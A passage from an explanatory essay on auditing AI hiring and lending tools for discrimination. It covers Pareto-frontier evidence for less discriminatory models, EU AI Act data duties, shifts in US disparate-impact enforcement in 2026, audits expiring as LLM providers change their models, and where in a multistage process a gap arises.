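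Cen and colleagues therefore suggest proving that a better model exists without building it. Suppose the employer's model has a 12-point gap in selection rates and a prediction error of 0.40. A less discriminatory alternative would be a model of the same size that matches that error with a smaller gap, such as 5 points. Researchers call the boundary between possible and impossible combinations of gap and error the Pareto frontier. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for a bound on this frontier, which a claimant can fit to as few as seven small models and extend to the size of the employer's model. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the developer used. The method worked in simulations on synthetic data, including some that violated the formula's assumptions.

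But Cen and colleagues measure performance by how well a model predicts the recorded labels. The firm with the overlooked women could therefore argue that a model that copies its reviewers' decisions performs better than one that finds every qualified person. To rebut this, the claimant would need evidence from a process audit that the labels were wrong.

The European Union's AI Act requires part of that inquiry for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must also document where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. A developer who took that last duty seriously would have to ask whether medical costs measure medical need, or whether arrests measure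 crime.

This is still less than a full process audit, because a developer can establish that past hiring decisions are a poor measure of ability without finding out whether any employer broke the law. The duty is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

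### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

American law still recognises disparate impact, but several federal agencies have stopped enforcing it. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's 1978 hiring guidelines were unconstitutional. Under those guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, a test that disadvantages a group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

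In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement disadvantages some group more than others, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that discarding the exam was itself discrimination.

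On the Office's reading, unequal results matter only if they make it likely that an employer discriminated on purpose. Claimants must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid purpose.

That would change what an auditor has to prove. Under the older reading, unequal selection rates and a lack of evidence that the tool measured anything relevant could be enough. Under the new one, the auditor would also have to investigate why the employer chose the tool. Causation might be easier to show for software than for a whole hiring department, because an auditor can compare the applicants the tool screened with those it recommended. It is less clear what would count as an outside cause if the tool measured a skill that depends on schooling.

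*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older reading. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, regards disparate impact as a way to check that a screening device measures what the job requires. This seems a good answer to the New Haven example when an employer drops a test that predicts nothing, but a weaker one when an employer abandons a useful test because of who passed.

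The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. But other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The EEOC itself has sent a proposal to withdraw its 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division also has fewer lawyers to bring cases, having lost about three-quarters of them between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to Walk's *Remedies Abandoned* (2026).

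Private claimants and states can still act. In March 2026 a federal judge in California allowed disparate-impact claims over a screening tool made by the software company Workday to proceed, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Mills reports that Workday asked the court in November to split a collective action by about 15,000 people alleging age discrimination into individual suits. The court will hear that request in March 2027. New York City's bias audits would not reveal this kind of discrimination because they do not cover age. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to the housing organisation NFHA (2026). Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

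### When an audit of a model expires

An audit of a tool describes the version that the auditor tested. Many firms now rent access to a language model from a provider, which can change or withdraw the model without the firm's involvement. Facchini tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate by asking models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each part of the study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 queries in all.

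Within a year, the providers had retired two of the four models in the first audit, and a third was no longer available by the route Facchini had used. The fourth kept its name but behaved differently. In every run, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities, but in the fourth model this premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

Facchini distinguishes two causes of such changes. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adjusting its safety filters. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. A customer may see no sign of either in the model's answers. Providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes, but gave less than promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

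The bias towards elite universities persisted, so a problem may remain after the audit that found it has expired. But a rule with a numerical threshold depends on the size of a disparity as well as its direction. A tool's selection ratio might fall from 0.82 in September to 0.77 by the following spring while its certificate was still valid in New York. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year, and a version label on every answer. Firms that run a model on their own computers can avoid the problem by not changing the model.

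A process audit of a fund's 2025 investments does not expire in this way, because changes the provider makes to the model in 2026 cannot affect whether those decisions were fair. If the fund used the model to make them, though, the auditor may no longer be able to run it and would then have to rely on stored inputs and outputs. The finding also applies only to 2025, so a clean audit does not guarantee that the fund's decisions are still fair if it has since replaced its partners or its software.

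### Whether a tool should replace people

A city deciding whether to replace its hiring managers with software needs both audits, because it must judge the software against the managers' existing decisions.

Suppose an independent work trial shows which applicants are qualified. The table compares the managers with a proposed tool and with an arrangement in which managers decide a random third of the cases and the tool decides the rest.

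| Who decides | Qualified men approved | Qualified women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Tool | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| Tool for two-thirds, managers for one-third | 87% | 75% | 11 points |

If the city audited only the tool, it might reject the tool for the 7-point gap and leave women with managers who treat them worse. If it audited only the managers, it might assume that any software would be an improvement. The city also needs to compare the two against a standard that neither produced, because if it used the managers' own past decisions, the managers would appear to make no mistakes and the tool would appear to make many.

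The New York bail study and its extension to algorithms used such a standard when they compared defendants of equal risk. The city could get more direct evidence from a trial that randomly assigns applicants to managers or to the tool. If managers will be able to override the tool after the trial, they should also be able to during it, because they may override it more often for some applicants than for others, which would make the last row of the table wrong.

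Even a tool with a smaller gap can do more harm if every employer uses it. A woman whom one manager underrates can apply somewhere else, but a shared model may reject her everywhere she applies. An audit of one employer's decisions would miss these repeated rejections.

### Why a gap persists and where to intervene

A process audit that covers several stages can show where a gap grows. Suppose 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys take up the violin. Later, 100 of the girls and 150 of the boys apply to the music school, which admits 40% of the women and 60% of the men. It ends up with 40 women and 90 men. If the school admitted women at the men's rate, it would have 60 women. If as many girls as boys applied and the school kept its old admission rates, it would also have 60. To reach 90, both have to change. (This assumes that the additional applicants are as good as the existing ones and that the school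 has room for them.)

An auditor who examined only the admissions model, the last stage, might expect correcting it to close the gap. If the model passed, the school might conclude that nothing needed fixing. Kasy warns against both mistakes more generally. Biased algorithms may not be a main cause of racial inequality, but accurate ones can still add to it. A wage-setting system, for example, might learn that some workers cannot easily move to another city and offer them less.

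Finding the unfair stage does not give anyone the power to change it. Tang and colleagues note that a designer can control how a model uses information, but often cannot control the social process behind the records. The music school can change its admission rules this year, but it would need the help of parents, teachers and probably the government to keep more girls in lessons. Tang and colleagues also cite a simulation of college admissions in which some causal fairness constraints conflicted with broader social welfare.

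Unfairness can also move from one stage to the next. Facchini cites research by Mejia and Parker on ride-sharing platforms that changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a request. The discrimination that earlier studies had found at that stage disappeared, but drivers instead cancelled on the same kinds of passengers after accepting their requests. An auditor who checked only the redesigned stage would have concluded that the change had worked.

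Evidence for this kind of audit may become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to scrap the annual report in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workers by type of job (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). The report doesn't show why a gap exists, but it helps investigators decide which employers and occupations to look at first.

### Whether new data would help

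Suppose a model recommends 80% of the men and 68% of the women who later earned good ratings from their managers, and the vendor offers to retrain it on more records. An auditor can test whether more records would narrow the gap by training the model on a quarter of the existing records, then half, then all. If the gap falls from 20 points to 15 and then to 12, more records will probably narrow it further. If it is 12 points each time, the model may lack information that would identify good female applicants, and more records of the same kind won't supply it.

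This test is part of a prediction audit, and it treats the managers' ratings as correct. If managers underrate women, more records will make the model better at predicting unfair ratings. The measured gap could fall to zero while the model still missed good applicants. The methods in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* can help show whether a disparity arose by chance in a small sample, but not whether the ratings were deserved. Answering the second question requires an audit of the ratings, for instance by comparing them with sales figures or blind reviews of the same work.

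The vendor may then need different data rather than more data. The maker of the hospital tool, for example, needed a better label, not more patients. If the gap comes from applying a threshold to a score, the vendor may not need new data. A process audit alone can lead to the opposite mistake. If it showed that the ratings were fair, the employer might decide that retraining was pointless, even though the model had seen too few women to learn which of them did well.

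### Does policy mostly need the process audit?

One could argue from these cases that policy usually requires the process audit. Remedies and upstream reforms concern events in the world, and examining a vendor's software cannot establish whether a firm owes its former applicants money or why girls give up the violin. Even the questions about tools depended on the labels, because a court cannot judge whether an alternative model performs as well, and a vendor cannot judge whether to retrain, without knowing how reliable the records are.

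The opposing argument starts from what regulators can control. A city can ban a hiring tool next month, but it cannot quickly change how children learn music or where poor families live. Tools are also easier to examine. An auditor can run the same application through a tool twice, changing only the name, but cannot repeat that test on a committee that met in 1973. A correction to one vendor's model can also reach every employer that uses it.

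A tool's output may itself be the decision people object to. The audit of pymetrics's predictions also examined how applicants lost their chance of a job, and it did not depend on how any employer had hired in the past.

The argument from control is right about where to act, but it does not establish what a regulator needs to know first. In the hospital case, the remedy was to change the software, but the investigators learned what to change by asking how illness leads to spending.

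The claim that policy usually needs the process audit is therefore too strong as a rule about what to examine. It is more plausible as a rule about how to interpret findings, since any finding that relies on recorded outcomes depends on how those outcomes arose. An agency that can conduct only one audit before a tool goes into use should probably audit the tool first, because the agency can still prevent the harm. It should also order the employer to keep its old records.
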